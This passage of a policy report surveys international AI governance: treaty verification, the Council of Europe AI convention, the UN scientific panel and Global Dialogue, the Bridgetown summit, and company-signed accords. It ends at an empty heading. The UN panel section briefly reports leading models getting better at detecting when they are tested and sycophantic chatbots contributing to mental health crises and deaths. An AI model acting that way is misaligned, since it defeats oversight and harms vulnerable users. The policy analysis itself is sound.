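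**On-site inspectors** could start work before any of this technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Keeping one inspector from each of two countries on duty around the clock takes about ten people, allowing for shifts and holidays. If each costs $200,000 a year, a site would cost $2 million a year, less than the price of 60 H100s, so money would not be the main obstacle for large data centres. Inspectors can also confirm that chips are switched off, which is much easier than confirming what running chips are doing.

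**Whistleblowers** can report things that sensors can't detect, such as an order to hide a project. Baker and colleagues suggest narrow programmes in which staff report privately to the verifier, so that trade secrets aren't made public. Interviews with engineers could reveal inconsistent accounts. Both methods have precedents and need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to their employer or government. They would work best in countries where employees can speak without fear of prison.

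Governments can gather **national intelligence** without permission from the country under suspicion. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check their first nuclear arms agreements, and an AI treaty could include a similar promise. But other treaty members can't easily judge the evidence unless the intelligence agency that collected it reveals its sources.

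### Why states refuse inspection, and the technical answers

A frontier model's weights, the numbers inside it, may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce but are easy to copy. An AI inspector with full access to a computer could copy the weights, the most valuable thing on it, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure a plant's uranium without being able to carry away a reactor. The code is also sensitive, because rivals could learn from it how to train a better model with fewer chips.

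Inspecting an army's AI systems could expose intelligence reports or war plans, and even the amount of computing the army uses could help an enemy guess what it is preparing. A list of data centres would also show an enemy where they are, which matters more under a treaty such as the MIRI draft that authorises attacks on data centres. A treaty could exempt military computers, but this would leave out some of the systems that rivals fear most.

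States may also distrust the inspection equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, after American politicians had called for location tracking. Nvidia denied it. Chinese officials would have even more reason to worry about a treaty device that reads traffic in their data centres, and American officials would feel the same about one made in China.

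Most technical proposals aim to give inspectors a conclusion without revealing the underlying data. Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, hides a program's data from outsiders and can prove which program is running. Two governments could agree on a test, run it on a model inside the protected hardware, and receive only the result. The developer could supply a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and inspectors would compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough for this against a well-funded government.

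Recomputing the sample in a trusted data centre would give similar protection. Both sides would examine the building and its machines, and the only information to leave would be whether the sample matched. Sensors outside the chips reveal even less, since a power meter can't copy a model, but they also provide weaker evidence.

Governments might accept equipment that reveals tampering, even if it can't prevent it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends this standard and compares it to the IAEA's, whose seals work the same way. Each side could also choose devices at random from a shared stock and take some of them apart to look for hidden functions.

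Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate power, especially if the equipment can also switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

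## The Council of Europe convention on AI

In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international agreement on AI, a framework convention that aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It restricts only how people use AI, which doesn't require counting chips or monitoring data centres, and it has no rules on AI chips or compute.

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and has 46 member countries. It began studying the idea of an AI convention in 2019, and a committee started drafting one in 2022. The EU and 11 non-member states also took part, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Mexico, but China and India did not. According to the Council's explanatory report (2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry joined the negotiations as observers.

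### What governments would have to do

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) covers an AI system's whole life, from design to retirement. Governments must ensure that AI activities respect human rights and try to prevent the use of AI to undermine courts, elections or public debate. They must also apply general principles such as privacy, equality and transparency.

A welfare office might use an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit. If the system can significantly affect human rights, the government must ensure that the office documents how it uses the system and that rejected applicants get enough information to contest the decision. Applicants must also be able to complain to a public authority. If the office's website has a chatbot, the office would normally have to tell visitors that they aren't talking to a person.

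Governments must also have measures to identify and reduce risks before and during a system's use. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use and after any major change. Each country needs supervisors who are independent of the people they oversee and have enough money and expertise. An existing body, such as a data protection authority, could take on this role.

Article 16, the provision closest to a ban, requires each country to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because each country makes its own assessment, one could ban live face recognition in the street and another could allow it without either breaking the treaty. The Global Call for AI Red Lines instead proposes a common list of bans.

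Critics find these duties vague. "As appropriate" or a similar phrase appears more than a dozen times in the first 25 articles. Villalobos and Maas argue that most of the duties repeat well-established international rules. A country may comply by keeping its existing laws.

The drafters reply in the explanatory report that they wrote the principles "at a high level of generality" so that countries could apply them as circumstances change. They also wanted to make sure that existing human rights apply to AI, not to create new ones. The need to adapt is a good reason not to name particular technologies, but it doesn't explain the lack of firm minimum standards. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers poisons that nobody has invented yet and still sets exact limits and deadlines. The AI convention would probably have the most effect in countries with little AI law of their own.

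### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration later.

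The explanatory report says the other measures may be administrative or even voluntary. A government could therefore try to meet its duty by encouraging an industry code of conduct, although it would still have to respect its existing human rights obligations.

Since 2020, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, an advisory body of national legislators, had wanted companies covered. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports the Assembly's regret that the draft "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Ævarsdóttir (2024), who wrote the Assembly's report on the draft, urged member countries to apply the obligations fully to companies when ratifying the convention. She expected regular reports and peer pressure to bring progress over time.

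The drafters also expect governments that choose the looser option to change their approach as their regulation of companies develops. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the treatment of public and private bodies partly to the treaty's origin in the Council. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, so they usually affect companies through national law.

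By October 2026, only three signatories had declared how they would apply the convention to companies. Norway chose to apply the obligations directly, the EU said it would do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The clause matters most for the United States, where many of the largest AI companies are based, but which has not declared a choice.

### Why defence is outside the treaty

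The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence" because they are outside the Council's remit. The drafters took the wording from the Council's founding statute. The convention therefore can't fill the gap left by the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

Under a separate exception for national security, a government need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The explanatory report says that AI used in ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. Dual-use systems are also covered when their intended use is unrelated to security. For example, if a country's army and its tax office bought the same software, the convention would apply only to the tax office's use of it.

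An intelligence agency that used AI to watch its own country's citizens in peacetime could fall outside both this convention and any treaty on autonomous weapons. Older human rights treaties would still apply. In the Council's member countries, people could complain to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting their options in the national courts.

For frontier AI, the exception for research may matter more than the one for defence. The convention doesn't apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. So a government would have no general duty to regulate a company while it was training a frontier model. The drafters softened this by telling the parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that emerge in research.

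### A conference without inspectors

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. Each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public bodies and companies. The conference can discuss these reports, hold public hearings, help settle disputes, and recommend how countries should interpret the text. It can also consider amendments and additions.

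Its recommendations will not be legally binding, and it will have no inspectors and no power to impose penalties. It has no fixed timetable for meetings. The Council's secretary general calls one when necessary, or when most of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers ask for it. Any party can leave the convention with three months' notice.

Light supervision is less of a weakness in this convention than it would be in a chip treaty. A person who has lost a benefit or a job because of an AI system has a reason to complain, and journalists and courts can investigate, whereas a secret training run may go unnoticed outside the company. But people can complain only if they know that an AI system affected them, so the duties to keep records and inform people are probably the most useful part of the convention.

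### Signed by 21, ratified by one

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reported 21 signatures and only one party, the EU, which had ratified in May 2026.

Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, gave the same totals in late October 2026. The signatories are the EU, 15 Council members outside the EU (including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine), and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately, but the EU has declared that the convention will apply throughout its territory.

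The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified in the last week of October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027. It therefore did not yet bind anyone, including the EU, in December 2026.

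The Dutch database shows that Britain and Norway have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it does not list France. Some published accounts are wrong about this, including an update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, which says that all three countries had ratified and that the treaty would take effect on 1 November 2025.

Ratification is slow partly because governments first change their own laws. Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the Swiss communications office (OFCOM), lists public consultation on the necessary law for spring 2027. This pace is normal for the Council. Its convention on cybercrime, which had the same ratification threshold, opened in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004.

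### The case for a treaty in two steps

Villalobos and Maas examine whether governments should write a framework convention on AI that is open to every country. This convention would be separate from the Council's treaty, and protocols would add the specific rules later.

They argue that this suits AI because nobody knows what future systems will be able to do. They cite the writer David Collingridge's argument, known as the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to control when it is new but hard to change by the time people understand its effects. Treaties with many members are difficult to amend, so a detailed treaty written now could fix the wrong rules for decades, while protocols could be written later, when there is better evidence.

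The two-step approach could also keep rival countries in one system. Villalobos and Maas fear that the United States and its allies might write one treaty on model safety, while China and poorer countries wrote another on sharing AI's benefits. A framework convention could include both aims in general terms and leave the harder arguments for later.

The danger is that later never comes. Governments can join the main treaty, take credit for acting, and then refuse the protocols that would cost them something. Some may also treat the vague duties as all they need to do. Villalobos and Maas cite an argument by the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück that governments choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols are likely to be slow as well. They compare how long several frameworks waited for their main additions to take effect:

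| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between their entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |

The ozone treaties are the exception, and they had the advantage of a few producers who could sell substitutes. The delays in the table include both the time taken to agree a protocol and the time taken to ratify it. Governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, three years after the climate convention took effect, and then took more than seven years to get enough ratifications. A protocol on AI could be out of date before it took effect.

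Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The main treaty would set specific rules where governments already agree, such as bans on certain dangerous systems, and include basic compliance checks from the start. It would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. Countries that comply would gain access to markets or to AI's benefits.

The economic incentive is the strongest of these ideas. States can easily satisfy a duty to negotiate without agreeing on anything, as the nuclear powers have shown since promising disarmament negotiations in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Access to advanced chips would be a more powerful reward than most, so even a convention about applications might rely on chip controls.

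The Council of Europe's convention names no future protocols, sets no dates for negotiating them and offers no economic reward for joining. A country that took no part in the drafting can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if the Council invites it with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Villalobos and Maas point out that India has stayed out of the Council's cybercrime convention partly because it had no role in writing it.

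### Could it take a protocol on frontier models or chips?

The preamble says that the convention "may be supplemented by further instruments" on specific issues, and the conference of parties can discuss such additions. According to the explanatory report, governments are expected to make major changes through protocols. Ordinary amendments are meant for smaller matters and take effect only when every party has accepted them.

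The cybercrime convention is a precedent. Some governments wanted it to ban racist material online, but the United States objected on free speech grounds. The Council put the ban in a separate protocol, which opened for signature in 2003. The United States joined the main convention but not the protocol.

A protocol on frontier models would fit the AI convention fairly well. Article 16 already mentions testing before first use. The protocol could specify which models need testing, who should test them, and which results the parties must share. It could identify those models by their training compute, as the EU's AI law does. To cover training as well as release, it would have to apply to research that the convention now exempts. It could not cover military models, because defence is outside the Council's remit.

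Chip production would fit badly within the convention. The drafters' examples of activities in an AI system's life range from planning and data collection to operation and retirement, but do not include making processors. The explanatory report also says that the convention does not aim to regulate AI technologies as such, or expressly regulate the economic side of AI.

The convention's membership also doesn't suit chip controls. The United States and Japan have signed, and the Netherlands is covered through the EU, but South Korea, Taiwan and China are outside it. South Korea could ask for an invitation, but Taiwan would probably not get one, since most governments don't recognise it as a state.

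### The Munich draft

In 2024 a group of experts working with the Technical University of Munich published a draft Convention on AI, Data and Human Rights for public comment. Like the Council's treaty, the draft starts from human rights rather than hardware. The group did not have to satisfy 57 governments and the EU, so it was freer to propose strict duties, but for the same reason no government has promised to accept them.

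## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The United Nations has drawn most of the world into talks on AI that create no legal duties, whereas the Council of Europe has asked a limited group of countries to accept such duties. Since 2025 the UN has had two bodies for civilian AI, a scientific panel that reviews the evidence and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

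### From the Global Digital Compact to two new bodies

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. In it, governments promised a panel and a dialogue on AI but left the details open, and they took 11 more months to settle them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets out those details. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025.

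| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Task | Review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
| Output | One report a year, plus shorter briefs | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| Meetings | Co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year | Up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York |
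| Length of life | Three-year term | Sessions arranged for 2026 and 2027 |

The General Assembly may extend both bodies when it reviews the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. If it does nothing, the Dialogue could end after two meetings.

Guterres recommended the 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The United States, China and Germany have two members each and South Korea has one, but the Netherlands and Taiwan have none. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

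Neither the scientific panel nor the Global Dialogue may deal with military AI. The resolution doesn't mention AI chips, and it refers to computing only as something developing countries need help to build. It provides no new budget. UN staff have to support both bodies from existing resources, and the resolution invites voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations.

### The panel's first report

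The panel published its first findings just before the Geneva session of July 2026. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and leading models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested.

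The report also covers present benefits and harms. For instance, radiologists have used AI to find breast cancer earlier, and more than 3 million researchers use protein structures that the AlphaFold system predicted. But chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes have contributed to severe mental health crises, including some deaths.

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Governments also face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence before they make costly decisions, but it may arrive too late for them to act. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma that supporters of a framework convention cite.

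The panel's mandate requires reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it does not say which institutions or rules governments should choose. Wyckoff reports that the co-chairs refused to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the evidence. This makes it easier for Chinese and American scientists to sign the same report. However, the panel advises a discussion forum that has no limits to tighten, unlike the Montreal Protocol's expert panels, which advise a meeting that can vote to tighten a limit.

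The panel also has no right to test unreleased models or see a company's records. Since its job is to review existing research, it will often learn of a danger after the developers do.

In a Tech Policy Press article of 8 July that Wyckoff cites, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. Dignum had moderated a discussion at the Geneva session the day before.

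The panel's rules offer some protection by requiring candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so after appointment. According to the report, the panel had full discretion over the content, and its members don't represent their governments or employers. But if an AI company accepted the UN's invitation to contribute money, it would help pay for an assessment of its own products. The resolution requires the UN to publish such contributions, which would reveal the conflict of interest but not remove it.

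Aneja and Gupta (2026) argue in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that both the report and the Geneva discussions described harms without clearly identifying the companies and governments responsible. A body that needs the cooperation of all those governments has an obvious reason not to name them.

### The Geneva session of July 2026

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first full session on 6 and 7 July, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because nearly every country belonged to UNESCO when it adopted its AI ethics recommendation in 2021. But many governments had certainly been missing from the main talks. In the United Nations'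 *Thematic discussion 3*, a co-chair of the safety session cited the panel's finding that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, were not meaningfully involved in those talks.

The organisers consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Pakistan asked for shared computing power and a role in writing the rules.

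These priorities make sense for a government whose officials can't test an AI model and whose companies can't afford to train one. A limit on frontier training would bring it no immediate benefit, and it might fear being kept behind permanently. Aneja and Gupta object that the UN assumes more access to AI is always desirable and pays too little attention to who profits from it.

The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote the official summary themselves, so it did not commit any government. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

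- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that countries build the capacity to use it and weigh the risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit.
- Governments and companies should protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

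In the safety session, several speakers wanted national rules that could work together without being identical. Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the 2027 session. Even this would take detailed work. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, said that "transparency" in one international standard means being able to explain a model's results, while in the EU's AI law it means providing evidence such as system logs. Infosys had tried using AI to match the various rules, but got only a rough first version.

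Bahrain's minister mentioned exploratory work on a study for a "global AI treaty initiative", which is still several steps away from a draft treaty.

### What the United States said

Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, told the Dialogue that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry was "agile enough" to deal with AI security. She said that industry, unlike government, knows the state and direction of AI development intimately. She meant this as a reason to rely on companies, but it could equally justify requiring them to report what they know.

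The United States sent officials and gave a speech, so Aneja and Gupta overstate the case when they criticise its absence. But it does oppose UN oversight. At India's AI summit in February 2026, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

A narrower arrangement may be possible. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that a State Department official saw some use in international coordination. Governments could, for example, exchange reports of AI incidents without giving the UN authority over American companies.

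The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The session's co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance, which their predecessors did not have to do. These understandings will feed into the review of the Compact. This is the closest the UN process has come to a negotiation, though any understandings would be non-binding.

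### The Bridgetown summit and shared pools of chips

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers left military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a text, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). They expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

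The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Governments, businesses and charities would work together on the pools to give each country access to a basic level of computing power.

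A modest pool might have 1,000 H100s. At the 2022 price of $34,000 each, they would cost $34 million, plus the building and electricity. If they ran at 40% utilisation for 30 days, they could do:

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That would be far too little to train a leading frontier model, but it would let researchers adapt existing models to local languages and test them. The scientific panel's brief on capacity-building, published the day before the summit, recommends such tests because models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages. The total is also just above the limit at which the MIRI draft would ban a training run, so a treaty that strict would have to monitor even these pools.

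Shared pools of computing power could support a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, in which countries accept inspection in return for access. A pool's operator could record who used the chips and for how long, so their use would be easier to check than if the same chips were spread among dozens of owners. But nobody at Bridgetown is reported to have made inspection a condition of access.

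Shared pools could also become unnecessary, as the IAEA's planned bank of nuclear material did when the superpowers supplied countries directly. The United States now wants to export American chips, models and services directly to partner countries. A government that can get chips this way may see little reason to share a regional pool, and a pool would probably have to buy most of its chips from American companies anyway.

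### Guterres's request for a framework within a year

At the summit, Guterres asked governments to develop a worldwide framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he proposed starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime, and basic requirements for independent oversight.

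The UN's news service described a less urgent request. In its report, republished by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres calls on governments to "begin discussions" on the framework. Governments could begin talks quickly without coming close to finishing a framework by November 2027. The report also gives a longer list of elements, including basic transparency requirements and help for countries that need it to carry out the measures.

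Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said of the framework before the summit, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. That should make it easier to accept, but it is hard to see how oversight could be independent and credible if a company could refuse to take part. Guterres did not name a body to carry out this oversight, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue has the power to inspect anyone.

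He went further at the Security Council the next day. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and accountability for the companies that build these systems. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which the public trusts because governments hold their makers to account. But it is mostly national regulators that hold them to account, using legal powers to ground aircraft or withdraw drugs. A UN framework would need governments to give their own regulators similar powers over AI.

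### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Some campaigners want a short list of bans first. Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the General Assembly in September 2025, before she became co-chair of the scientific panel. More than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, had signed it. The call warned that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and make engineered pandemics and mass manipulation more likely. It asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026.

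The campaign left governments to choose the bans but offered examples, including bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. A government could accept the nuclear ban without changing how companies train models, because it restricts a use of AI. The ban on self-copying or self-improving systems restricts what a model can do, so someone would have to test models before release and perhaps during training.

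Governments that disagree about privacy or free speech may still agree that certain outcomes are intolerable, so a short list of prohibitions may be easier to negotiate than a full regulatory system. The ban on blinding lasers is a precedent for acting early, and the panel's evidence dilemma also supports setting some limits before a disaster occurs.

The call's deadline was never realistic, because it gave governments about 15 months to agree on bans and a way to enforce them, while the UN took 21 months to go from promising a discussion forum to holding its first full session. By early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement and the UN had not begun negotiating one. Talks on autonomous weapons, one likely red line, will continue until 2028.

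Support for the general idea has nevertheless grown. Global Issues reports that 32 countries and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier AI models, and participants at Bridgetown urged others to support such an initiative. The signers could form the core of a group that negotiates a text, though the call itself doesn't ban anything.

### What a seat for every country is worth

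Small countries raise problems that the chip producers might overlook. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at Bridgetown that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of buying them. Pax Silica's members have no particular reason to put either rule in their declarations, but Barbados can propose both in the UN on the same formal terms as the United States.

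Wide membership is also useful because an attack can pass through whichever country is least prepared. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Common incident reports and testing methods would become more useful as more countries adopted them.

The UN has no power over the production of AI chips. The General Assembly can't force the United States to license a chip or the Netherlands to withhold a lithography machine, and the United States and China can each veto a binding decision by the Security Council. Taiwan has no seat in either body. The UN could at most endorse an agreement that the producers had already made.

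Reaching consensus is also slow for a technology that changes this quickly. The slowest rate in the panel's report has the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about eightfold in the 21 months between the Compact and the Geneva session. Voting would be quicker, but it would not bind the United States.

Guterres's departure adds to the uncertainty. He first raised AI with the General Assembly in 2017 and has made it one of his main causes, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026. As of 24 November, the UN had not selected his successor, who will be in office for almost 11 of the 12 months he allowed for the framework. A resolution backs the panel and the Dialogue, but the framework is so far only his request. At least one candidate for the post has called for regulating AI like nuclear weapons, so the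 next secretary-general may be just as ambitious.

Cuts to UN funding could do more damage than a change of leader. Nextgov reports that President Trump has ordered officials to leave several international bodies and reduce American contributions to others. The UN's AI bodies already depend on existing staff and voluntary donations. Even a modest programme of testing and incident reporting would need specialists, and AI companies can pay them far more than the UN can.

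## Agreements that companies sign alongside governments

Companies and civil society groups can speak in the UN's talks on AI, but governments decide the outcome. Under some other arrangements, companies sign the text themselves or sit on the body that writes it. Their signatures don't create a treaty, because only states and organisations of states, such as the EU, can join one. Giving companies a formal role might still be useful, since they make the chips, train the models and know most about both.

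### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a treaty on cyberattacks in *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (Smith, 2017). The Fourth Geneva Convention protects civilians in wartime, and Smith asked governments to protect them from state cyberattacks in peacetime too.

Smith's first rule, according to MIT Technology Review's *Do We Need a Digital Geneva Convention?*, was that governments should not target technology companies or other private businesses. Governments would also have had to report software flaws to the manufacturer instead of hoarding them, show restraint in building cyberweapons, and help stop those weapons from spreading. Smith wanted an independent body, like the IAEA, to investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible.

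The rules would have served Microsoft's interests as well as the public's. Three months after the speech, the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about for years without telling Microsoft.

Governments never opened negotiations on Microsoft's proposal. Many intelligence agencies want to keep software flaws secret for their own use, and Microsoft couldn't put a treaty before the UN without a government to sponsor it. Governments also disagreed about whether they needed new law. A UN expert group on cyberattacks ended in June 2017 without agreeing on a report. The United States and its allies thought existing law was enough, while Russia and China favoured a treaty that would also have strengthened governments' control over online information.

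Microsoft turned to voluntary promises in November 2017, when Smith asked companies to pledge that they would "not help any government attack anyone anywhere", according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft's Smith Adds Cyber Red Cross To His Digital Geneva Convention Call* (2017). A law-journal comment, *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, had judged such a pledge more likely to succeed than a treaty because companies can adopt standards for themselves faster than governments can agree on them.

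Two voluntary accords followed in 2018. In April, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and promised not to help governments attack innocent civilians and businesses. That promise was narrower than Smith's wording, since a government can argue that its target isn't innocent. In November, President Macron of France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace. More than 50 countries and several hundred companies and other groups endorsed it. The United States joined only in 2021, and Russia and China did not join.

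The companies made their promises quickly, but Smith's original aim was to restrain governments, and a company can't promise anything on a government's behalf.

### Reporting under the Hiroshima Process

Companies' promises should matter more in AI, because companies build most of the systems that worry people. In 2023 the G7, then led by Japan, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima Process. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has published companies' reports on how they follow the code.

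The questions cover the code's 11 actions, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies describe how they assess and manage risks, report incidents and share information. A developer might explain who attacks its models before release to look for weaknesses, and who decides whether the results are good enough.

Nobody inspects the companies to check their answers. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD lists the participants on its website but does not endorse or certify them. The reports still have some value because employees and journalists can compare a company's public description with what it does.

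Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged to take part in the first round, but few others have joined since. The OECD counted 25 reports from that round, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* also reports that 25 organisations had published reports by 4 May 2026.

The OECD released a shorter version of the framework that month, which it expects to help small and medium-sized companies in particular. It has also matched the questions to several other risk management systems (OECD, 2026). Companies may report at any time, but the OECD (2026) asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis.

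More reports from small companies would reveal little about frontier models, which only a few large companies can afford to train. Requiring all of those large companies to answer the same detailed questions every year would be more useful. The G7 shows little sign of doing this. Wyckoff points out that the texts G7 leaders adopted after the May update did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

### The ITU's commission

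In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the AI for Good Global Commission. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes the commission as an attempt to connect the executives who build advanced AI with politicians from around the world.

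ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists 44 founding members. Most are executives, with 27 from companies and investment firms, eight from national governments and six from international organisations. The other three are the head of the mobile operators' trade association, the chair of a business leaders' non-profit, and a priest who runs a technology foundation.

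Jensen Huang and Cristiano Amon, the chief executives of the chip designers Nvidia and Qualcomm, have seats. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design AI chips for their own data centres, are also represented, but TSMC, ASML and the memory makers are not. The eight governments are Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore and Togo, none of which has authority over a tight bottleneck in the chip supply chain.

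The AI for Good Global Commission can't bind anyone. According to *About the Commission*, it meets once a year, studies questions about AI and issues calls to action. Its three subjects are public trust, access to AI, and using AI on global problems. At the first meeting, on 8 July, members called for urgent action on all three, the ITU reported.

The commission will also examine how the concentration of compute and data affects AI, according to ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*. Huang knows more about this than almost anyone, but he has a conflict of interest because Nvidia earns most of its revenue from selling compute.

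The ITU modelled the new body on its Broadband Commission, which has promoted internet access for more than 15 years. That model works when companies and governments want the same thing, as they did when phone companies could profit from connecting more people. It is less suited to deciding what companies should not build or sell.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

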